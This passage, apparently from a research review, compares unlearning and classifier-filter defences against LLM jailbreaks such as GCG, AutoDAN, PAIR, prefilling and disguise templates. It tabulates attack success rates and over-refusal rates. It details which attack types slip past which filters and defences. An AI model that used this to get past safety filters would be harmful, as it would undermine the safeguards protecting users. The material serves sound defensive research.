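Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They trained on a random 100 of the 200 standard requests in HarmBench and tested on the other 100. All the defences used the same 100 training requests, with no jailbreak prompts. They claimed that unlearning has a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns some harmful answers also stops giving others that never appeared in its training.

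They tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on the plain requests and on five kinds of jailbreak: ten hand-written prompts, three automated attacks that adapt to the target model (AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR), and prefilling, which controls the start of the answer. They scored the results with the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 unseen requests and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each version refused, both as percentages.

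| Training | Plain | Hand-written | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 4.0 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 11.6 |
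| Circuit breaking | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 29.6 |

Refusal fine-tuning barely helped. Under AutoDAN, it cut the attack success rate from 91% to 78%, while Safe Unlearning cut it to 1%. Under PAIR, the most effective attack on most of the defended models, the rate was 80% without either defence, 69% after refusal fine-tuning and 15% after Safe Unlearning. The results for Mistral-7B were similar, at 94%, 77% and 4% under AutoDAN and 73%, 65% and 26% under PAIR. Two other automated attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 48% and 81% of the time after refusal fine-tuning, but 1% and 7% after Safe Unlearning.

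The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little because each ASR column, apart from the hand-written prompts, is based on only 100 requests. The difference between 1% and 4% is three answers, and a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The gap between refusal fine-tuning and the four strongest methods is far too large to be chance.

The same contrast appeared in larger models. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three versions of Qwen2.5, with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights. For the largest, the ASR under GCG was 53% with no added defence, 62% after refusal fine-tuning and 1% after Safe Unlearning, with almost no change in MMLU or MT-Bench scores. They didn't report results for these models under PAIR, the attack that Safe Unlearning had handled worst.

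Two features of the design make the contrast somewhat larger than it would be in practice. The version with "no added defence" had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless conversations, which can weaken a model's existing safety training. It answered a quarter of the unseen harmful requests without any jailbreak, so it was probably an easier target than the model Meta released. The refusal fine-tuning used only 100 examples, none of them jailbreaks, whereas a developer could also train on known jailbreaks, as Lu and colleagues did.

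The random split also makes the ripple effect less surprising than the paper's title suggests. HarmBench's designers made its requests distinct, but a random half of them should still cover most of the benchmark's themes. A model tested on an unseen weapons request had probably unlearned the answers to other weapons requests. Researchers would have to leave a whole category of harm out of the training set to show that unlearning answers about theft also removes answers about bomb-making.

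### Deleting knowledge or avoiding an answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how the model represents requests and answers. They mapped internal activations from the original Llama-3.1 in two dimensions, with similar texts close together. Plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but jailbreak prompts moved the same requests into new clusters. Harmful answers grouped together, apart from harmless ones, whatever the topic. On this account, refusal training teaches the model to refuse requests in the plain cluster, and a jailbreak moves the request out of that cluster, while unlearning acts on the answers, which stay clustered together.

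Their results support the first half of this explanation. Under AutoDAN, refusal fine-tuning had an ASR of 77% on the requests it had trained on and 78% on unseen ones, so the jailbreaks caused nearly all of its failures and the new topics almost none. Unlearning sometimes had a larger gap between trained and unseen requests. On Mistral-7B, for example, the ASR of Safe Unlearning under PAIR rose from 17% on trained requests to 26% on unseen ones. Unlearning's advantage over refusal training was more in resisting new attacks than in generalising to new topics.

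Lost knowledge is a less convincing explanation for Safe Unlearning's effect on harmful requests outside its training set. A hundred answers can't contain the facts needed for a hundred other harmful requests, so training on them can't directly target those facts for deletion. It can, however, teach a model to avoid harmful answers as a class, and the word-by-word probabilities suggest that it did. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of a stock opening phrase in the answer to one unseen harmful request fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the opening word "Here" barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. An opening phrase contains no dangerous knowledge, and a model can suppress such phrases in harmful answers while keeping them in harmless ones only if it still distinguishes between the two.

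Safe Unlearning also includes refusal training, but the refusals can't be enough by themselves, because refusal fine-tuning used the same ones and failed. They don't seem necessary for a low ASR either, since RMU and circuit breaking achieved one without them. Their main effect is to make replies readable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term, both models answered harmful requests with a meaningless repeated word, and the circuit-broken models also often produced nonsense.

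DPO, a standard method of preference training, matched Safe Unlearning to within two percentage points under every attack on Llama-3.1 when β was small. With a large β it was much weaker, at 42% under AutoDAN and 48% under PAIR. Zhang and colleagues count the small-β version as unlearning. But if a routine form of safety training can do as well as a method designed for unlearning, the results are better evidence for penalising harmful answers during training than for removing knowledge.

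They also cite perplexity as evidence, since it was highest for the methods that resisted attack best. But higher perplexity did not always go with better resistance. On Mistral-7B, the unseen harmful answers had a perplexity of about 21,500 after circuit breaking and 763,000 after Safe Unlearning, yet circuit breaking had the lower ASR under both GCG (1% against 5%) and PAIR (19% against 26%). A different model wrote those sample answers, and a model can assign low probability to one wording while still being able to convey the same content in another. High perplexity therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and testing that requires experiments that try to recover it.

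One of the Safe Unlearning paper's own checks suggests that the training leaves much of the ordinary knowledge behind harmful answers in place. The check used 100 harmless questions that drew on facts close to the unlearned answers, such as how cash machines work or what a private network connection is for. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral-7B to 99%. This is good for users, who can still get help with harmless questions on these subjects.

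### Refused questions and missed harms

Those 100 questions were plainly innocent. Safe Unlearning did much worse on XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. Llama-3.1 refused 4.0% of them (10 of 250) with no added defence and 29.6% (74) after Safe Unlearning. It refused 35.6% after small-β DPO. After circuit breaking it refused only 5.2%, with a comparable ASR under most attacks. The original circuit-breaking models were trained on XSTest prompts, but the retain set that Zhang and colleagues describe contains only ordinary conversations, so this comparison appears fair.

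The ranking was different on Mistral-7B, where Safe Unlearning refused 7.2% of the harmless prompts, circuit breaking 10.0% and small-β DPO 24.4%. Over-refusal evidently depends on the model as well as the method. On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning left the MMLU and MT-Bench scores within half a point of the undefended model's, so a developer who checked only those two tests would have missed over-refusal, the main drawback for users.

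Safe Unlearning also failed to block some kinds of harmful output. Many of PAIR's successful attacks used open-ended requests, such as for a persuasive article that denies a historical atrocity. Unlearning one set of instructions for a dangerous procedure weakens other versions because they share most of their steps, but dishonest articles can rest on entirely different falsehoods and so share no content to unlearn.

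To look for other weak points, Zhang and colleagues ran GCG against the Safe Unlearning version of Llama-3.1 on 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with 16 categories of risk taken from regulations and company policies. This is closer to a test of new topics than the HarmBench split. Many failures involved implicit harm, such as a biased result when the model was asked to sort people's profiles by nationality. Others depended on context or policy, since one provider might accept the same dating advice or technical instructions that another forbids. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the refusal-trained model on these requests, so it is unclear which approach handles them better. Refusal training does have an advantage here, because a developer can write a refusal for anything the policy forbids, even if the answer needs no special knowledge.

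### Unlearning that did not carry over

The strongest evidence against the ripple effect comes from Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (*Exclusive Unlearning*, 2026). They argue that no list of harmful examples can be complete, so developers should list what a model needs to keep and have it forget everything else. The method suits a model with one job, such as answering medical questions. The model generates varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every token the same probability. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen subject preserves the model's ability there.

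They applied this to four models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, keeping either medicine or mathematics. For comparison, they trained some copies with DPO on 40,000 preference pairs and others with gradient ascent on 40,000 listed harmful examples. All the copies also received the medical or mathematical training. The test combined 317 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts published by Zhang and colleagues, and a separate safety model judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the 2,000 jailbreaks built from the first 100 questions.

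| Model | Subject kept | Subject training only | DPO | Listed examples unlearned | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Medicine | 48.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medicine | 60.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Medicine | 39.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Medicine | 45.9 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 73.1 | 16.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
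| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 29.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Mathematics | 55.8 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mathematics | 54.5 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

After unlearning the listed examples, every model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on plain harmful questions. With jailbreaks added, the ASR ranged from 0% to 42.1%. Zhang and colleagues had found the same weakness in refusal training, which stopped plain harmful requests but missed disguised ones. DPO had a lower ASR than listed-example unlearning in six of the table's eight rows. Sasaki and colleagues describe DPO's remaining ASR as typically around 5% to 10%. Some of the Llama models fall in that range, but the results across both sets of jailbreaks run from 2.5% to 28.6%. Neither method was reliable, with average ASRs in the table of about 17% for DPO and about 21% for listed-example unlearning.

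Sasaki and colleagues also mapped the activations of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B just before each model answered, and found a similar pattern in both. Gradient ascent had disrupted the region containing harmful questions asked without a jailbreak. Jailbreak prompts shifted those questions towards the region of ordinary requests, and some of them avoided the disruption. Exclusive Unlearning disrupts the ordinary region too, so shifting a question there does not avoid the disruption.

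Removing everything outside one subject also weakens the model. After OLMo-2-7B kept only medicine, its score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its written answers on medicine were still rated 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 4.17 for the original model. The near-zero ASR therefore resembles the result of Lu and colleagues' experiment with random text, in which a model that had lost some of its general ability also became harder to jailbreak. Sasaki and colleagues cause this loss deliberately and protect one subject from it.

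The approach probably protects poorly against harmful requests within the subject it keeps. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model could still answer many general questions about health and biology after unlearning, because they were close to medicine. It may still answer dangerous questions about drugs or pathogens for the same reason, but the test questions came from general collections and weren't designed to check this. Light fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples also weakened the protection, bringing the ASR back to about 40%.

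### Refusal training that includes jailbreaks

Refusal training looked much stronger when its training data included jailbreaks. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared it with five methods that act on harmful answers, including Eraser, Safe Unlearning, circuit breaking and the paper's own method, CKU. CKU scores the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers (the parts that researchers believe store most factual knowledge) by how much they contribute to ordinary answers. It freezes the highest-scoring 80% and trains the rest with gradient ascent on harmful answers.

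On Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN succeeded 18.65% of the time against the original model, 6.54% after refusal training, 7.12% after Safe Unlearning and 5.96% after CKU. GCG succeeded least often after refusal training, at 1.92%, compared with 2.69% after CKU and 3.27% after Safe Unlearning. The order was the same for GCG on Llama-2-7B, at 2.31% after refusal training, 4.23% after CKU and 4.42% after Safe Unlearning. The large gap in the ripple-effect experiment did not appear in these results. Unlearning preserved general ability slightly better than refusal training did. Average accuracy on Llama-3-8B was 61.24% for the original model, 60.14% after refusal training and 61.18% after CKU.

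CKU's results also only modestly support the idea that harmful knowledge is stored in identifiable neurons. When Shi and colleagues chose the frozen neurons at random, the attack success rate under GCG was 2.16%, compared with 1.20% when they chose them by score. Most of the protection seems to have come from applying gradient ascent to a small part of the network, regardless of which part.

None of the defences withstood an attack that changed the settings controlling how a model picks its words, when the researchers also removed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The attack success rate (ASR) on the two models was 91% and 92% without a defence, and between 69% and 85% with one. With the system prompt in place, the ASR was between 6% and 17%. This attack requires more control than a normal chat window gives, but a method that had deleted the knowledge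 should have withstood it.

Part of that high figure may come from the judge. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Gibberish therefore counts as a success, which penalises circuit breaking and any other method that replaces harmful answers with nonsense. Refusal training teaches the model to use the kind of phrases on that list, so its narrow lead under GCG could be an artefact of the scoring.

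*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of judge on a much larger set of attacks. It combined prompts from six published attack methods with 50 harmful requests to make about 70,000 jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, the defences lowered the ASR only slightly, from 16.43% for the original model to 15.10% after refusal training, 15.65% after Safe Unlearning, 14.10% after CKU and 12.20% after the paper's own method, JPU. The differences were larger on Llama-2-7B, where the ASR fell from 21.15% to 15.20% after refusal training, 13.45% after Safe Unlearning, 8.15% after CKU and 4.44% after JPU.

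They trace the failures to the route that a jailbreak takes through the network. In a model trained with Eraser, they compared the weights that mattered most for plain harmful requests with those that mattered for successful jailbreaks. The two sets hardly overlapped in the middle layers but converged towards the end, just before the harmful answer. This would reconcile the two maps of activations. Sasaki and colleagues observed that disguised requests look different from plain ones as the model processes them, while Zhang and colleagues observed that harmful answers look alike as the model generates them. An unlearning method's success may then depend on which stage it disrupts.

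JPU acts on that path. During training, it repeatedly finds jailbreaks that still work on the model, identifies the 5% of connections that contribute most to them, and adjusts those connections so that the model refuses and its activations resemble those of safe answers. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning, but the loss rewards refusals to jailbroken requests and has no term that makes particular harmful answers less likely. JPU is therefore closer to refusal training on jailbreaks, confined to a small part of the network. It also had the lowest over-refusal rate in their tests. With JPU, Llama-3-8B refused 1.60% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 3.20% for the original model and 6.00% after ordinary refusal training.

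JPU's lead should be partly discounted, however, because its training overlapped with the test. Five of the six attack methods in the test also supplied templates for training, and the training and test requests came from the same list of 50, although Wang and colleagues kept the training and test templates separate. The sixth method was new to JPU and succeeded only 3.19% of the time on Llama-2-7B, which is encouraging, but they didn't report the other defences' results on that attack alone. Their scores for the older attacks match Shi and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place for every earlier defence, so they are almost certainly the same measurements and don't add independent support for CKU.

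A third comparison gave results much closer to those of the ripple-effect study. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a model produce a harmful answer, find the word that contributes most to the harm, and locate the layers that did most to produce that word. They then calculate a small change to those layers that suppresses the word, while limiting how much the change disturbs the handling of harmless text. They trained on AdvBench and tested on jailbroken versions of questions from two other collections.

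The ASR in those tests was between 5.7% and 7.9% for SafeLLM, between 11.7% and 24.5% for DPO, and between 34.6% and 71.5% for supervised fine-tuning. The methods also differed in how much their ASR rose on new questions. On Llama-2-7B, SafeLLM's ASR rose from 5.1% on jailbroken training questions to 7.9% on the harder of the two new collections, while DPO's rose from 8.8% to 24.5% and supervised fine-tuning's from 30.1% to 71.5%. This is better evidence that refusal training carries over poorly to new questions than the HarmBench split is.

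Some of the baseline figures are odd, though. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 37% of the plain harmful requests in the training set, whereas Qi and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 1.5% for the same model on different requests. Either the judge too readily counted answers as harmful or the set-up had weakened the model's refusals. Li and colleagues also describe SafeLLM's forgetting as irreversible, but their ASR and perplexity figures can't establish that.

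### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because each group meant something different by refusal training. In the ripple-effect study it meant 100 plain requests paired with refusals. Lu and colleagues used prompts from successful attacks, and their refusal training had about the same ASR as unlearning on those attacks. DPO also trained on the harmful answers, and its results ranged from excellent to poor depending on β. Sasaki and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.3 and chose 0.3, the top of the range, because it preserved enough of the model's medical or mathematical ability. Judging by the ripple-effect study, a smaller β would probably have made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but done more damage to its other abilities.

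"Unlearning" covered just as wide a range of methods. Sasaki and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts but not their Safe Unlearning method. Their listed-example baseline used plain gradient ascent with no refusal examples, while also training the model on 40,000 medical or mathematical examples. That additional training may matter a great deal, because medical training alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's attack success rate (ASR) from 18.1% to 60.3%. The results are good evidence that simple unlearning can fail when a developer also specialises the model, but they don't refute the ripple effect for Safe Unlearning on a general-purpose model.

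The choice of model also made a large difference. Sasaki and colleagues tested a version of Eraser that had an ASR of 0.7% on Llama-3.2-3B and 45.1% on OLMo-2-7B, with the same forget set, medical training and jailbreaks. Results for plain gradient ascent varied similarly between models. A good result on one model may therefore not hold for another, even one of similar size.

Attack success rates on undefended models also varied between studies. Under AutoDAN, the undefended Llama model had an ASR of 91% in the ripple-effect study and 18.65% in Shi and colleagues' study. The versions of Llama differ slightly, but the first group had fine-tuned theirs on harmless conversations and used a trained classifier as judge, while the second used the released model and matched refusal phrases. A defence can show much less improvement when the attack rarely works on the undefended model. Over-refusal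 also varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B trained with Safe Unlearning refused 29.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts in the ripple-effect study, while Llama-3-8B trained with the same method refused 5.44% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

In five of the six studies, the method with the best overall results was the one that the researchers had just invented and tuned. The exception is the ripple-effect study, which describes Safe Unlearning as a light extension of NPO and not a main contribution. It found that circuit breaking and small-β DPO did about as well as Safe Unlearning, and this result is the least likely to reflect researchers' preference for their own method.

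## Experiments that set unlearning against filters

When people can use a model only through a chat window, unlearning is worth using only if it does something a cheaper filter can't. Direct comparisons are rare, and the two main ones used ordinary questions instead of jailbreaks. Most of the evidence on how well filters resist attacks comes from experiments that didn't test unlearning.

### A simple filter against RMU

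Thaker and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024, using WMDP. Their filter was Llama-2-7B, a small general model not trained for filtering. For each question, they asked it whether the question concerned subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question was on such a subject but didn't suit an exam, the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. They filtered the questions rather than the answers because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which leaves no content for an output filter to check.

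They also tried adding one line to every question, telling the model to answer incorrectly if the question could help someone make a weapon. They took the figures for RMU and for SSD, another unlearning method, from Li and colleagues' WMDP paper. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

| Test | Original model | RMU | SSD | Added instruction | Filter |
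|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 50.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 35.0 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
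| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 5.48 | 6.81 | 6.48 |

RMU suppressed far more of the dangerous material than the filter did. The original model's biology score was 38.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU removed 32.5 of those points and the filter only 16.2. If the main model always answered wrongly when told to, the filter caught only about a quarter of the biology questions. Li and colleagues never applied RMU to chemistry, so RMU's 45.8% there is the original model's score, and the filter's better chemistry score doesn't show that filtering works better than RMU.

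The filter did much less damage than RMU to neighbouring subjects. RMU cut virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and computer security from 65% to 45%. The filter left them at 48.2% and 64%. RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by only one point because these are just two of its 57 subjects. College biology and college computer science changed little, so RMU mainly damaged the subjects closest to the dangerous material.

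The filter also lowered the MT-Bench score, from 7.33 to 6.48. This was a bigger drop than RMU caused, perhaps because many ordinary requests about computing don't look like exam questions.

Thaker and colleagues assumed "honest but curious" users, so these results are not evidence about jailbreaks. That assumption favours a filter that reads requests. They accept that instructions in the prompt may be easier to get around than unlearning, but add that researchers had also extracted supposedly forgotten text from a model fine-tuned to unlearn it.

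### When the list of forbidden topics grows

Developers usually need to block more than one topic, and Thaker and colleagues found that a weak filter can fail badly as the list gets longer. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, they asked Llama-2-7B whether each answer mentioned anyone on a list of forbidden authors. With two names on the list, the system answered 75.3% of the permitted questions correctly, but with ten names this fell to 9.9% because the filter blocked nearly everything. GPT-4 filtered the answers almost perfectly, and so did a small classifier they trained on top of Llama-2-7B.

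Pan and Wang tried to solve this problem in 2026 with ICCU, a system of readable refusal rules. Each new request to forget something adds rules to a shared store without changing the existing ones. In their longest test, 20 requests naming five TOFU authors each arrived one after another, and the store grew to 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by no more than two percentage points as later ones arrived, and the system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of questions about other authors.

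They also compared ICCU with methods that change the weights. Each method had to remove biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry, and the table gives accuracy in percent after all three rounds.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
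| ICCU as a filter | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.7 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| NPO | 27.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 29.3 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| ICCU as a filter | 25.6 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 60.6 |

Repeated unlearning severely damaged the Llama model. After RMU, its MMLU accuracy was close to chance, whereas a different model lost only one point when Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity from it. Some of that difference may be due to tuning, which strongly affects RMU's results, so these figures suggest that successive rounds are risky but don't show that a single careful round would be.

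The WMDP scores that Pan and Wang report for ICCU overstate its performance. They derived its rules from the WMDP questions and then tested it on the same questions, while Li and colleagues had kept those questions out of RMU's training. Pan and Wang also set the first check's threshold so that at least 95% of the forget-set questions would pass to the second check, so a refusal rate of around 95% is unsurprising. The TOFU results are more convincing, because ICCU still refused 94% to 95% of the forbidden questions after rewording.

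They also re-ran the 2024 exam-question filter on these newer models. With Qwen3-14B, it refused 47.0% of the WMDP biology questions but also 28.4% of MMLU. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 39.5% and 14.5%. The filter's instructions hadn't changed, so a prompted filter's false alarm rate evidently depends heavily on the model that runs it.

Trained classifiers had a different weakness, which translation exposed. A classifier that caught every forbidden TOFU question in English caught only 11% to 20% in Russian, depending on the length of the list. ICCU caught at least 94%, because it compares meanings with a multilingual embedding model. It also had refusal rates of 94% to 100% on TOFU against two families of fixed jailbreak prompts. Pan and Wang didn't report the same attacks on the unlearned models, so even this study doesn't compare unlearning with filtering under attack.

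### Blocking a single topic

Filters might do better with only one thing to block. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping anyone make a bomb without affecting their other answers. They counted an answer as harmful only if it gave accurate, usable detail well beyond an encyclopaedia entry. The attacker could read the instructions given to the model and its filters and see token probabilities, but had no access to the weights.

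Safety training alone did not stop every attack. Five of the seven commercial models tested resisted all 321 known jailbreaks, and the other two, both versions of GPT-3.5, failed against 4% to 7% of them. But a family of hand-written requests about one type of device succeeded against every model, between 20% and 100% of the time, in samples of ten answers.

They then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 to refuse, using 3,725 known attacks. Known jailbreaks and PAIR stopped working entirely. The hand-written requests still succeeded 10%, 50% and 60% of the time on the three copies respectively, and an automated search attack succeeded 97%, 51% and 0% of the time. Refusal training on jailbreaks again protected best against attacks that resembled the training examples.

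For the filters, they used a stricter measure than the attack success rate. They lowered each classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, then counted how many requests it also blocked from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. For example, if one jailbreak gets a harm score of only 0.02, the threshold must fall to 0.02, and the filter then blocks any harmless request that scores 0.02 or higher. They considered a filter broken if it blocked more than 5% of the AlpacaEval requests at this lowered threshold.

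All five existing classifiers failed under an attack aimed at the classifier itself, which raised the cost to between 31% and 100%. The best of the five, a prompted GPT-4o, had a cost of no more than 0.24% under three other kinds of attack but 100%, the worst result, under this one. Wang, Hughes and colleagues suggest that its greater ability created this weakness.

The researchers' own filter reads the request and the answer together, clearly separated from its instructions, and works through a checklist. A separate program blocks the answer if any check is positive or if the filter's reply is not in the expected format. Volunteers found six workable attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used the results to improve the instructions. The finished filter had a cost of 0.12% under four of the five kinds of attack. Under the fifth, one of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently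 got through. The filter has no threshold to lower, so the paper records this single failure as a cost of 100%.

The standard is severe, since one reliable jailbreak counts as total failure. It suits a topic where a single good answer could do great harm, but we learn little from it about how much effort an attacker would need to get past each filter. The study also tested no unlearned model and left circuit breaking to future work. That is a pity, because unlearning should be most likely to work on one narrow topic that depends on technical knowledge.

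### Which filters stop which attacks

How well a filter works depends heavily on the kind of attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a trained classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts, but 50% under a template attack, 20% under a code-based attack and 12% under an attack that obscures the text. Llama Guard had not been trained on any of these three attacks.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, by Luo and Han, measures this more thoroughly. Luo and Han chose five of 19 attacks that worked well on undefended models, then ran them against filters on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak. Each attack got between 5 and 80 tries at each of 100 harmful goals, and it succeeded on a goal if any try worked. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) across the two models, in percent. The first column combines two attacks that use prompts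 optimised on other models.

| Filter | Optimised prompts | Answer-style templates | Disguise templates | Prompts written by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–100 | 92–94 | 100 | 91–95 |
| Perplexity, input | 1–100 | 92–94 | 100 | 94–96 |
| Prompt Guard 2, input | 0–71 | 0 | 57–59 | 94–96 |
| WildGuard, input | 0–3 | 2 | 23–26 | 60–72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, input | 17–18 | 16–17 | 26–30 | 62–64 |
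| Llama Guard 3, output | 4–17 | 3–4 | 97 | 39–41 |
| WildGuard, output | 12–24 | 6–9 | 60–65 | 35–38 |
| GuardReasoner, output | 6–17 | 4–6 | 90–93 | 35–42 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, output | 46–96 | 52–54 | 100 | 91–96 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, input | 0–16 | 0 | 19–21 | 48–50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, output | 3–11 | 2 | 55–56 | 9–11 |
| Both pairs together | 0–3 | 1–2 | 16–20 | 4 |

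The perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, nearly eliminated one of the optimised attacks but had no effect on the other four. The best input filters worked well against templates but let through most of the harmful goals when another language model wrote the prompts. Output filters did better against those prompts, but most did poorly against disguise templates, and Llama Guard 3 stopped almost none of the disguise attacks.

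Input and output filters therefore each catch some attacks that the other misses, but the benefit of using both depends on the type of attack. Adding the output pair to the input pair cut the attack success rate for model-written prompts from about 49% to 4%, but for disguise templates only from 19–21% to 16–20%.

Methods that rewrite the request without blocking it were much less effective. The best combination of them cut the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 30.5%, compared with 94.6% for the four filters together.

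Luo and Han repeated the test with 200 HarmBench requests on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models released in 2026. Without filters, prompts written by another model succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 92% on Gemini. With all four filters, those rates fell to 0% and 6%, but disguise templates still succeeded 13% of the time on Gemini. The filters also refused 8.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts on GPT-5.4-mini and 7.2% on Gemini, while the unfiltered models refused none.

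These figures probably overstate how well the filters work. Luo and Han picked the attacks for their success on undefended models, so an attack designed around a particular filter could do better. They also tested only attacks that fit in a single message, and left out the most capable commercial models, whose built-in safeguards kept the ASR near zero in pilot runs.

### Attackers who keep trying

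In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026), Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji measured how much protection is lost when an attacker can revise a failed request. They first tested each defence once on 300 HarmBench requests. They then gave another language model up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 goals, letting it read the replies and rewrite its prompts, as in PAIR.

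Two of the defences change only what the model reads. A self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence combines both, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace the answer with a refusal if it looks harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

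| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, one try | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, one try | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good after one try, but after ten tries spotlighting had failed almost twice as often. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have picked spotlighting, the weaker defence.

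Most of the rise came from repetition. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the layered defence failed on 11 in the fixed test. With ten tries per request, it failed on 41 when the attacker couldn't see the replies and on 48 when the attacker could. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would therefore help only a little, though the sample is too small to measure the difference well. Some requests must also be much harder to get through than others, because if every try had the same independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 64% of the time, well above the 45% that Bayoumi and colleagues measured on Qwen.

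A filter can weaken the defence behind it, as happened in their abandoned first design. That design applied the protective rewriting only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky, so that ordinary users would not be affected. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. The final version protects every request, but it also refuses more harmless prompts. On XSTest, these refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The added instructions caused most of these refusals, while the check on the answer provided most of the extra security.

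### The missing comparison

No published study appears to test unlearning and a modern trained classifier on the same base model against the same adaptive attacks. Researchers who propose an unlearning method tend to compare it with earlier ones, as Wang, Jian and colleagues did with JPU. Those who study filters often exclude defences that require retraining, as Luo and Han did, because many businesses can't retrain the models they use.

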